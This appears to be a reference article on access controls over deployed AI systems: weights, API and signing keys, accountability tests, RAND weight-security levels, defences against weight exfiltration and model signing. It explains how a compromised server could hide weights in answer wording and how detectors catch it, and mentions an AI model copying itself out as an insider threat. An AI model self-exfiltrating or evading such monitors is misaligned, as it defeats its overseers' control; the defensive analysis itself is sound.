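# Technical access controls over AI model weights, compute and signing keys

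## What does it mean to direct a deployed AI system and to be accountable for it?

Technical access controls over an AI system are the passwords, cryptographic keys, storage arrangements and hardware restrictions that determine who can use the system, change it or shut it down after its developer deploys it. The system is usually a large language model, a program that writes text, and increasingly operates other software, by predicting one fragment of text after another. Developers, cloud companies, chip makers, customers and governments each hold some of these controls or want to. Comparing the controls requires defining some terms, explaining what "directing" a model involves, and setting a standard of accountability strict enough that an arrangement can fail to meet it.

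### Weights, compute and three kinds of secret

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. RAND, an American policy research institute, warned in a 2024 report that an attacker who obtained them would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". The weights are data, so anyone with a copy, suitable software and enough hardware can run the model without asking its developer. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download (open weights), while others keep them and let users reach the model over a network (a hosted model).

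Compute means the chips, servers and data centres that a model runs on. Large models need a lot of it at once. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reports in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that it splits each model across tens of chips or more and uses chips designed by Amazon, Nvidia and Google.

A hosted service uses access credentials to identify its customers. The most common is the API key, a long secret string that a customer's software sends with every request. Anyone who has the key can use the service, but the key doesn't give them a copy of the weights.

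Encryption keys, by contrast, make stored data readable only to whoever has the key. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* describes a scheme in which a business keeps such a key in its own cloud account, and Anthropic uses it to encrypt certain data that the business stores with Claude. If the business disables the key, Anthropic loses the ability to decrypt that data within about an hour. Disabling the key doesn't stop Claude, because the key protects the business's data and not the model. A developer can also encrypt the model's weights, and the key to those matters much more.

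The holder of a signing key uses it to attach a digital signature to a file, message or log entry, without hiding the content. Other people check the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the signing key signed exactly that content.

### Five acts of direction

Directing a deployed model means doing one or more of five things. Running it means having it process inputs on computers. Instructing it means supplying text that steers its answers. Altering it means changing the weights, or the surrounding software and settings, so that the same input tends to get a different answer. Stopping it means ending its operation for one user or for all users. Copying it means duplicating the weights, which someone could then run elsewhere.

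Someone who can direct a deployed AI system in one way cannot necessarily direct it in others. A paying customer, for example, can instruct a hosted model without having access to its weights. Instructions also carry different levels of authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company assigns each instruction an authority level and tells its models to prefer the higher level when two conflict. At the top is a small set of hard rules that neither the businesses that build on the model nor their users may override. This ranking relies on the model's trained behaviour and no technical control enforces it, so it works only to the extent that the model follows it.

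Commercial arrangements spread the five powers further. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells access to other companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, after a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates. The developer has no access to those accounts, to the logs or to what customers type. AWS therefore runs the model and can stop it on Bedrock, while the customer instructs it. Altering the model may require both the developer and AWS to act. Anthropic reported that a fix it made in 2025 reached Bedrock two days after it reached Anthropic's own platform.

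This division exists partly for financial reasons, because few developers own all the data centres they need, and partly because of distrust. The bank Wells Fargo wanted to keep its records of Claude's use in an environment it manages, under its own keys, while Anthropic ran the software that looks for misuse. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reproduced a statement in which the bank's chief information security officer praised that split. Secrecy is a reason to involve fewer parties. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* recounts that OpenAI wrote in October 2023 that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with its partner Microsoft.

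Open weights remove this division of control. A person with adequate hardware can run, instruct, alter, stop and duplicate their own copy, but has no power over anyone else's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly found that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace, as summarized in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

### One request, from login to answer

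Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company asks an in-house application built on Claude to summarise a file. The handler first logs in to the company's network. The insurer's administrators can block access by closing the account, and its systems can record the login.

The application then has to identify itself to Anthropic. It may send an API key or exchange a token from an outside identity provider, such as Microsoft or Okta, for a short-lived pass, in which case that provider could also refuse access. Anthropic's *Authentication* describes three types of API key, which differ in whom they act as. A personal key acts as a particular user and stops working when that user leaves the organisation. A service account key acts as a named software account. An older type, the workspace key, acts as "No one" and keeps working after its creator leaves. Anthropic rejects expired keys, and the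 insurer can disable a key temporarily or delete it permanently. The insurer can access a log of logins and administrative actions for six years, according to Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*. If every claims handler works through one service account, though, Anthropic can see only which account made a request, so the insurer has to identify the handler.

The handler's questions reach Claude through the insurer's server. Anthropic advises businesses to have their own server create a new request, because anyone who uses a web page can read an API key embedded in it. The server adds the insurer's standing instructions and the claim file. Whoever maintains the server can block, reword or copy the handler's question, and the handler may never know.

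The request now reaches Anthropic, whose automated safety classifiers (programs that sort content by apparent risk) examine it. If the insurer had bought Claude through Bedrock, the request would go to AWS instead. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may block a request when it detects apparent child sexual abuse material in an image, and may suspend a customer who breaks the terms or does not answer its enquiries.

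Software then assigns the request to a group of servers. Someone can alter the answer at this step, as Anthropic found in August 2025. A routing error sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs, and the answers got worse. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine rebalancing of traffic on 29 August increased that share, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose first message went to the wrong servers was likely to have the next ones sent there too.

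A deployed AI system produces its answer one fragment at a time. The chips use the weights and the text of the request to compute a probability for each possible next fragment, and other software picks one. Whoever operates the machines can refuse to run the system by switching them off, and the engineers who maintain the software can alter the answer without changing the weights. On 25 August 2025, a faulty setting on some of Anthropic's servers occasionally gave high probabilities to fragments that should almost never appear, and a few people who had asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. Anthropic attributed all of that month's problems to infrastructure bugs. Its evaluations had missed the decline in quality that users were reporting, and its privacy rules slowed the diagnosis by limiting which conversations engineers could open.

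The answer returns through the insurer's server, which can once again withhold, edit or store what it receives. What Anthropic keeps depends on the contract. By default, it deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, but it may keep flagged material for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*. Some customers have an agreement, described in *API and data retention*, under which Anthropic stores neither the prompt nor the response after returning the answer, but still keeps the classifier results. In June 2026, Anthropic tightened its retention rules for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days' storage on every platform that offers them, with an exemption for some organisations.

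On Bedrock, AWS holds the record of such a request. It stores the traffic of Anthropic's Fable models, may have its own staff review what the classifiers flag, and does not share the stored material with Anthropic. But AWS's *Data retention* notes that for certain models, customers must accept a setting that lets AWS pass data to the developer. The same question to the same model can therefore leave evidence with different companies, or leave very little evidence.

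### Answering to a forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional tribunal, a superior or a journalist. Bovens wanted a meaning narrow enough to test, since "accountable" often means little more than "responsible" or "well behaved".

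Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of a sanction. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens thinks a sanction must be possible, because otherwise the actor merely supplies information. The sanction need not follow in every case or come from the forum. An ombudsman, for example, typically exposes a failing and leaves parliament to apply the pressure. Sanctions can also be informal. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, faced courts over allegations of nepotism and corruption, and Bovens also counts the ruin of her public image as a consequence.

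Bovens's definition leaves out transparency and control, which people often take for accountability. Transparency is not enough because a particular body may never examine the published information. The political scientist Arthur Lupia disagrees with Bovens about control, and calls an agent accountable to a principal whenever the principal can exercise control over the agent. On Lupia's definition, a company that can switch off a customer's access already holds that customer to account. For Bovens, that power is part of an accountability relationship only if the customer has to explain itself and the company judges the explanation. Bovens's usage is better for access controls, because Lupia's would make every working off-switch a success by definition.

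Bovens wrote about European public bodies, but his definition of accountability also applies to companies, since he allows the actor to be an organisation. It does not apply to the AI model itself. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) describes an AI agent with broad access to a supercomputer, assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. A human scientist in that job takes care partly because a blunder could affect their own future. If the agent blunders, the response involves the people and institutions that deployed it, and they are the ones a forum can call to account.

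Many people may contribute to what a deployed AI system does. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell whom to blame. A forum can hold accountable the whole organisation, its head, every member equally, or each person for their own part. Bovens considers the last option the most morally adequate, but it requires the most evidence. The claims handler's request passed through at least two companies, the insurer and Anthropic. If the insurer had used Bedrock, AWS would have run the model instead of Anthropic, though Anthropic would still have made it.

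### A test with four conditions

The following test turns Bovens's definition into something that can be checked against a technical control. It is this reference's own construction, and in places it is stricter than Bovens. A control makes its holder accountable for an act when:

1. others can attribute the act to a particular person or organisation;
2. somebody had limited that actor's authority before the act;
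3. a record of the act exists that the actor cannot rewrite;
4. a separate body can demand reasons and impose consequences, or have them imposed.

The definition requires attribution because it refers to an actor and that actor's conduct. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* later supports this requirement by quoting a 2015 formulation by Olsen, in which accountability includes establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility. A key that acts as "No one" does not meet the requirement. A personal key shared among colleagues is worse, since it attributes their actions to the key's owner.

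The requirement that limits be set beforehand departs furthest from Bovens, who would call it accountability when a parliament forces out a minister over a decision that no rule forbade. The argument for being stricter is that the holder of a technical control often writes the rules for its use, and could declare afterwards that whatever it did was allowed. Bovens himself considers legal accountability the least ambiguous type because courts apply detailed standards. However, an operator with unlimited emergency powers would fail this test even if it faced a searching inquiry afterwards, and many people would call that operator accountable.

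Bovens allows the actor to supply the information used to hold it to account. That may be enough for a government department, because witnesses and paper copies survive elsewhere. But a computer system's administrator can sometimes edit the only log, so accountability requires a record outside the actor's control. By Anthropic's own account, when its reviewers open stored conversations with its most capable models, a log that they cannot suppress or modify records each access. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a further service that gives eligible customers a signed, append-only record of occasions when staff viewed their content. Customers can verify this record on their own machines. It gives the employee's department and a reason code but never the employee's name, and it omits automated processing. The signature also cannot reveal a viewing that Anthropic's tools failed to report.

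Whether such a log passes depends on who the actor is. An individual reviewer does not control the log, but Anthropic as a company does run the software that generates it, and the customer's check protects only entries already in it. Customers can also destroy evidence, because content they delete through Anthropic's compliance interface disappears immediately and permanently, according to Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration*.

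Bovens accepts a superior as a forum, so a manager who questions an engineer would meet the requirement for a separate body if the engineer is the actor. If the company is the actor, its own management would not count, but a court or regulator would. It is less clear whether a customer would. Customers can ask questions and take their business elsewhere, which is a kind of consequence, but Bovens doubts that clients and interest groups are always full forums, because they often lack the means to judge and sanction.

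Engineers have proposed other lists of requirements. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) summarises one from a companion paper by Tallam, whose four constraints are traceability, auditability, controllability and recovery. The first three roughly match attribution, the protected record and the limits on authority in the test above. Recovery has no counterpart there, but it is useful to whoever has to repair the damage. Tallam's list does not include an outside body, so a company could meet all four constraints without answering to anyone else.

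### Security and accountability

Security measures keep out people who aren't authorised to access a system. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit, keeping them on secure servers and restricting access by role, chiefly to prevent theft and tampering. RAND's five security levels for weights are likewise based on the strength of the attacker each level can withstand. Accountability concerns people who already have valid credentials and are authorised to use them.

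Anthropic traced the faults of August 2025 to its own deployments, so even a perfect defence against intruders would not have prevented them. It later published a detailed explanation, addressed to the public at large. Bovens allows an obligation to explain to be informal or even self-imposed, but he requires that the explanation be given to a specific forum.

Accountability still depends on keeping keys secure. If a thief uses the insurer's key, the log will wrongly attribute the thief's requests to the insurer, however well the log resists tampering.

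## What can a holder of the model weights do, and how well are weights guarded?

A developer can cancel a stolen API key, but it cannot revoke a stolen copy of its model's weights, because the copy works on any suitable machine and never needs to contact the developer. A developer that wants to control who uses its model therefore has to keep the weights from leaving its systems.

### What a copy includes

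Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without an account, and the developer receives no record of their questions. The copy doesn't include the developer's safety classifiers, which run on its own servers. It does include the model's trained habit of refusing certain requests, but anyone holding the weights, whether public or stolen, can train the model further on new examples (called fine-tuning) until it stops refusing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, say that this takes little money or effort when the weights are public, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it for another purpose.

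A thief also avoids the cost of training. RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, cites estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, the thief then needs only computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. That is an average, however, and a large model needs many chips at once to produce even one token. A criminal gang would find those chips harder to get than a government would.

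The file also lacks the software that spreads a large model across chips and serves many users quickly, as well as the tools and standing instructions that turn the model into a product. A capable engineering team could write replacements for these but could not produce the developer's later versions, so a stolen model falls behind the original service as that service improves.

A copy of the weights gives its holder no power over the original service. If someone stole Claude's weights, the insurer's claims handlers would still get their answers from Anthropic's servers. Changing those answers through the weights would require permission to replace the file the servers load, which is separate from permission to read it. RAND limited its 2024 report to theft, copying and mimicry, and left protection against tampering to others. A high rating on its scale is therefore evidence that a company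 can keep its weights secret, but only indirect evidence about who can alter the model.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and compiled 38 methods that could help someone steal model weights. They include guessing passwords, exploiting software flaws, bribing employees, tampering with equipment before delivery and seizing the building by military force. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods somewhere. Some require only cheap equipment, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into.

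RAND also sorted attackers into five classes, which it calls operational capacities and numbers OC1 to OC5:

- OC1: amateurs.
- OC2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
- OC3: criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- OC4: the standard operations of leading state agencies.
- OC5: the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

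The experts estimated the chance that a single operation in each class would succeed with each method against an average technology company. In an example from RAND's announcement of the study (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. Eight of the 38 methods are probably out of reach for the first three classes but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals could overlook them. The scores summarise expert opinion, and the experts agreed much less about states than about amateurs and criminals.

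The five security levels match these classes, and each includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption, login with a second factor, a log of access |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, logs of all sensitive interactions |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage, restricted software interfaces, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
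| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, hardware protection for logs, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

SL3 is the first of RAND's security levels to address insider threats. RAND warned that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2.

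In 2024 RAND only sketched the levels, describing them as a rough aid and expressly not as a standard that a company could comply with. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published on 25 August, sets out the middle level in detail. It specifies 262 controls, adapted from a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), against 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months.

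### What SL4 and SL5 would add

At SL4, a company uses special-purpose hardware instead of software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. This hardware connects the weights to the outside and limits how fast data can leave, and reviewers get time to examine material before it goes. RAND also calls for a security team that other departments can't pressure into compromises. In 2024, RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

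A non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force has been trying to work out what that would involve. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk given in May 2025, described a group of about 40 people from across the industry. The group's technical side alone had 100 people by March 2026, when the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) was published. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion.

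Against such an attacker, the draft calls for a network with no connection to the outside world. The machines that handle the weights directly sit in smaller zones within it, called weight enclaves. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only software that the company has tested and digitally signed. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and anything above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold classified information, and nobody works alone in the most sensitive areas. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. It started with buildings and chips because those take years to plan.

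This design is mainly for a company whose AI does AI research internally. The draft network contains no publicly accessible components, so a public chatbot could not run on it. RAND likewise exempted weights in production use from complete isolation, and thought off-the-shelf products could not feasibly defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A developer could respond by keeping its most capable model on the isolated network and selling a weaker one, which would leave customers depending on a less protected model.

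Several parts of the plan are unsettled. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet employees well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between enclaves against a state. If nobody can, training one model across distant sites may become impractical. The draft treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but leaves specific defences to later versions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the present course, AI will automate much of AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

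### Fewer copies and fewer people

RAND's priorities in 2024 included centralising all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, because a thief needs only the worst-protected copy, such as a duplicate that a researcher left on a test server. Selling access through cloud companies makes centralisation harder. AWS, for example, runs other developers' models in accounts that those developers cannot enter, so the safety of the weights depends on AWS's precautions as well as the developers' own.

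RAND also recommended reducing the number of people authorised to access the weights. Some experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number was cut to roughly the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Their objection has some force, because the people who train, test and study a model all need to use its weights.

But much of that work doesn't require reading the file. A company can require staff to use a small, closely examined program that runs a test or a round of training and returns only the result. If the program has no command for returning the weights, employees can do their work without being able to copy them. SL3 combines such interfaces with approval by several people for sensitive operations. An attacker could still look for a flaw in the program or attack the machines it runs on, where the weights must normally be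 decrypted for use. SL4 therefore adds confidential computing, in which the chip is meant to prevent even the machine's operator from reading the weights.

OpenAI has adopted some measures of this kind. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, the company kept internal systems offline unless someone had approved a connection, added biometric checks, and let employees work only on projects they were cleared for. OpenAI said these changes, reported in 2025, were part of a general investment in security and not a response to a particular incident.

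Restricting access this way also makes it easier to attribute an act to one person, which is the first condition of the accountability test set out earlier. The logs that RAND recommends could record which employee opened the weights and when, and hardware protection at SL4 would make those logs harder to falsify. But RAND's levels describe what a company should do for its own security, and they don't give an outside body access to the logs or authority to act on them.

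### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Weights are easier to guard than most secrets in one respect, their size. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in conversation, and that it is hard to send one unnoticed.

A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A thief could send that file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take about 9.3 days, giving the security team more time to notice. Storing each number in half a byte would halve both times but make the model somewhat less accurate.

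The limit has to cover all outgoing connections combined. Otherwise, ten servers limited to 10 megabits per second each could send a tenth of the file apiece and finish in under a day. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a hard drive, so it has to be combined with searches and locked equipment.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if an attacker controls the software and nobody notices the theft. They acknowledge that this works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. Staff can reduce those outputs by summarising results inside the enclave or by deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer.

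RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others called them ineffective and said they would severely harm legitimate use. Some of the disagreement may arise because the experts had different systems in mind. To make the theft of one terabyte take a full year, a company would have to hold all outgoing data to about 250 kilobits per second, or 2.7 gigabytes a day. That daily limit allows several hundred million words of plain text, which could be plenty for a research laboratory, but a large public service needs far more. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that companies serving models often have hundreds of gigabytes flowing in and out of their data centres each day.

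### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

Rinberg and colleagues looked for a way to protect a public service that must keep answering its users. They assume an attacker controls a server that runs the model and can change every answer it sends. An accomplice uses the service as an ordinary customer, asking questions and collecting the replies. Sending the weights as strings of digits would be easy to spot, so the attacker hides them in the wording of the answers. Where two words are about equally plausible as the next word, choosing one can stand for 0 and choosing the other for 1. The answers still read normally, but anyone who knows the code can extract the hidden data.

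The defence relies on how software picks each token from the model's probabilities, using random-looking numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Given the same model, question and seed, the software should pick the same tokens. The developer therefore records each question, answer and seed in a log that an attacker can't secretly change. A separate, trusted server reruns a random sample of these records and checks whether the honest process would have produced each token.

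Small mismatches occur even on uncompromised machines because computers round numbers as they calculate, and chips may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. This occasionally changes the result of a close choice between two tokens. Rinberg and colleagues estimated how likely each token was given this rounding noise, and flagged the ones that were too unlikely. An attacker who wants to avoid detection can then hide data only in differences small enough to pass as noise.

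On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the information an attacker could smuggle out to less than 0.5% of what would otherwise be possible, which slows a theft by a factor of more than 200. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. They give the daily traffic as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, but the calculation works only if they mean gigabytes. They also give the false-alarm rate as below 10⁻² in the abstract but as 10⁻²% in the introduction, a hundredfold difference in how many false alarms someone would have to investigate.

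The result for a terabyte is a projection from much smaller models. It assumes that the attacker has no other way to get the weights out, such as physical theft or a signal hidden in the timing of replies, and can't predict which answers the developer will check. It also assumes that the checking server and the log are trustworthy. Later work suggests that the method needs refinement. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found that their version of the 2025 detector raised false alarms on nearly all honest streams of answers, and that very slow leaks could escape even their improved detector. A slow enough leak of a whole model may be harmless, because the model will be obsolete by the time the thief has all of it, but a short secret such as an encryption key would take almost no time to send.

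### How secure are the leading companies?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to the Reuters account in Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

Named sources give the claim some support. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta repeats Brianna Rosen's statement to the Financial Times that neither company was fully at SL3, and that this was well below what they would need against a state like China. Rosen used to work at the White House National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect their models. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed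 Hackers* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state-backed hackers using advanced techniques. Anthropic maintained that no leading developer had reached the required level. Anthropic's own admission is stronger evidence than an anonymous rating, and the part about insiders is consistent with a level below SL3, because SL3 by definition includes stopping insiders.

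The companies did not dispute the rating in the replies Protothema summarised. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment and cooperation between government and industry. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

Better security could also slow the development of new models, according to Rosen, because it would require isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting employees' access. A company that took these steps alone could fall behind its competitors, which helps explain why measures that RAND said in 2024 were feasible within a year might still be incomplete. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought that the companies could do much more and should be required to.

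Few thefts of weights are publicly known. In 2024 RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The small number of known cases is weak evidence that weights are safe. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public, and advanced intruders often go undetected for years. A thief who copied a model would also leave the original file intact, so the victim might not notice the theft.

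### Copying abilities without copying the file

Someone without access to a model's weights can still reproduce some of its abilities through distillation, which involves sending the model many questions and training another model to imitate its answers. The builder has complete control over the new model and its weights. The new model may be weaker than the original, especially at tasks the questions didn't cover, and building it still takes computing power and skill. But it can cost much less than developing the same abilities from scratch.

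OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this. DeepSeek reportedly used OpenAI's models to develop systems including R1. The Decoder noted that DeepSeek had not commented on the allegation.

The defences described so far don't help much against distillation, because the answers an imitator learns from are the same ones customers pay for. The checks of Rinberg and colleagues would find nothing wrong with these answers, since the server is running the right model correctly. RAND's SL3 includes a limit on requests per set of credentials, but an imitator could try to get around it by opening more accounts. A developer can also withhold the model's intermediate reasoning so that imitators have less to learn from, though honest customers would then have less to check. RAND included distillation among its 38 attack vectors, and its experts agreed that the feasibility of such AI-specific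 attacks was highly uncertain.

Competitors can also learn how a developer built its model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (20 July 2026), covers the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. A competitor that learns an important technique can train a strong model if it has enough computing power and data. Such knowledge can fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, so a data-transfer limit measured in gigabytes can't protect it.

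The report identifies 44 attack vectors and proposes five levels of protection, modelled on those for weights. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people or systems hold all of an important method. RAND considers insights harder to protect than weights but thinks most leading developers may already follow many of the lower-level practices. The higher levels could require isolated buildings and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Limits on what researchers can discuss with colleagues are likely to slow the development of new ideas.

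### Publishing the weights

Some developers choose to publish their models' weights. After that, guarding the developer's own copy no longer keeps the model from anyone, and the developer can't withdraw copies that others have downloaded. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button". The developer can release a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

Part of the case for publishing weights is that it gives users more control over the AI they run. A hospital or government that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to the developer, and the developer can't cut off its access or change the model without its consent. Researchers can examine the weights directly and repeat each other's experiments on a model that stays the same. Published weights also let people adapt a model to languages and purposes that its developer would never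 have found profitable. Özcan and colleagues cite the software platform GitHub, which counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, 98% more than the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. They admit that direct evidence of economic benefit is limited and rely largely on studies of open-source software in general.

One argument against open weights is that people with harmful aims get the same freedom. They can remove the safeguards, and the developer can neither see what they ask nor suspend them. A licence that forbids certain uses may be hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people working for the Chinese military allegedly used its models anyway. Özcan and colleagues worry most about future models that could help someone with average expertise create a pathogen or carry out a cyberattack. As of July 2025, they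 had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warned against treating that as proof of safety.

Supporters of open weights can reply that this argument concerns models more capable than most published ones, and that criminals can misuse hosted models too. The case for withholding a model depends largely on how much it would add to what people can already get. Withholding it prevents little harm if a comparable model is already available for download, and still deprives researchers of its benefits. But if the model would be the first to provide a dangerous ability, any testing that might change the decision to publish has to happen before release, because nobody can reverse publication.

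Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system along these lines, in which a developer could share a model more widely as the evidence of its safety improved. This seems more sensible than a general rule for or against publication, but someone has to decide what evidence is enough. They found no commonly adopted standard for that decision in 2025, so one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

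## What does a signing key authorise, and what does a signature prove?

A server will normally load whatever weights are in the right folder, even if someone has altered them. Digital signatures let the server's operator check that the files are the ones the developer released. They also protect software updates, logins and firmware, the low-level software that starts a device. The holder of a signing key can therefore have a good deal of power over an AI system without possessing its weights.

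### Hashing, signing and checking

Signing starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number called a digest. The common hash function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same digest, changing even one bit of the file gives a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest.

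Anyone can compute a digest, so a digest doesn't identify where a file came from. If a developer posts a model and its digest on the same website, an intruder who replaces the model can replace the digest too. The developer therefore signs the digest with its signing key, also called the private key. Hurst (2026) explains in *Where else does P-256 live?* that calculating the matching public key from the private key is easy, but calculating the private key from the public key should take far too much computation to be practical.

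In ECDSA, a widely used signature method, the private key is a large random number d. The public key is Q = dG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve and dG means adding G to itself d times under the curve's own rule for addition. To sign a digest h, the signer picks a new secret number k, calculates the point kG and takes its horizontal coordinate as r. The signer then calculates

s = (h + rd) / k

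using arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed large number, as hours do on a clock. The signature is the pair (r, s).

Someone checking the signature knows h, r, s and Q, but not d or k. They calculate (h/s)G + (r/s)Q. Since Q = dG, this equals ((h + rd)/s)G, which is kG, so its horizontal coordinate should be r. If anyone has changed the file, h is different and the result almost certainly won't match. The signer must never use the same k for two different files, because anyone could then use the two signatures to work out k and, from it, the private key.

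All of this depends on how hard it is to find d from Q. On P-256, a popular 256-bit curve, the best publicly known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ (3.4 × 10³⁸) operations. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) notes that experts generally treat this level, "128 bits of security", as the minimum.

### From the developer's key to the server

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published the OpenSSF Model Signing specification in 2025. Suppose a developer uses it to sign a model released as a folder of several weight files, a configuration file and the table used to split text into tokens.

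1. The signing software hashes every file and lists the names and digests in a manifest.
2. The developer signs the manifest, so one signature covers the whole folder.
3. The software saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, leaving the weights as they were, and the developer publishes everything together.
4. A server operator downloads the folder and checks the signature against a public key or identity that the operator already trusts.
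5. The operator's software hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest. By default, an altered, missing or extra file makes the check fail.
6. If both checks pass, the server loads the model.

The specification covers making and checking signatures. It doesn't require anyone to refuse an unsigned model, so the operator has to build that rule into its own loading software.

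The operator also has to get the public key from somewhere safe. If it comes from the same page as the model, an intruder could replace the model, sign the replacement with a different key and post the new public key beside it. One solution is a certificate, which is a statement, signed by an organisation the operator trusts, that a public key belongs to a particular developer. The specification also supports Sigstore, a service that checks the signer's login and issues a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. The developer then has no long-lived private key to lose, but anyone who takes over its login account can sign models as the developer.

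Hashing a one-terabyte model at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes. An operator in a hurry might check a model only when it arrives, not each time a server loads it. Someone with write access to the storage could replace the weights after the check.

### Powers that depend on keys

| Key | What its holder can do | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Release-signing key | Approve a model or software update | Make altered weights pass the check |
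| Firmware-signing key | Approve the software a device starts with | Make altered firmware pass the check |
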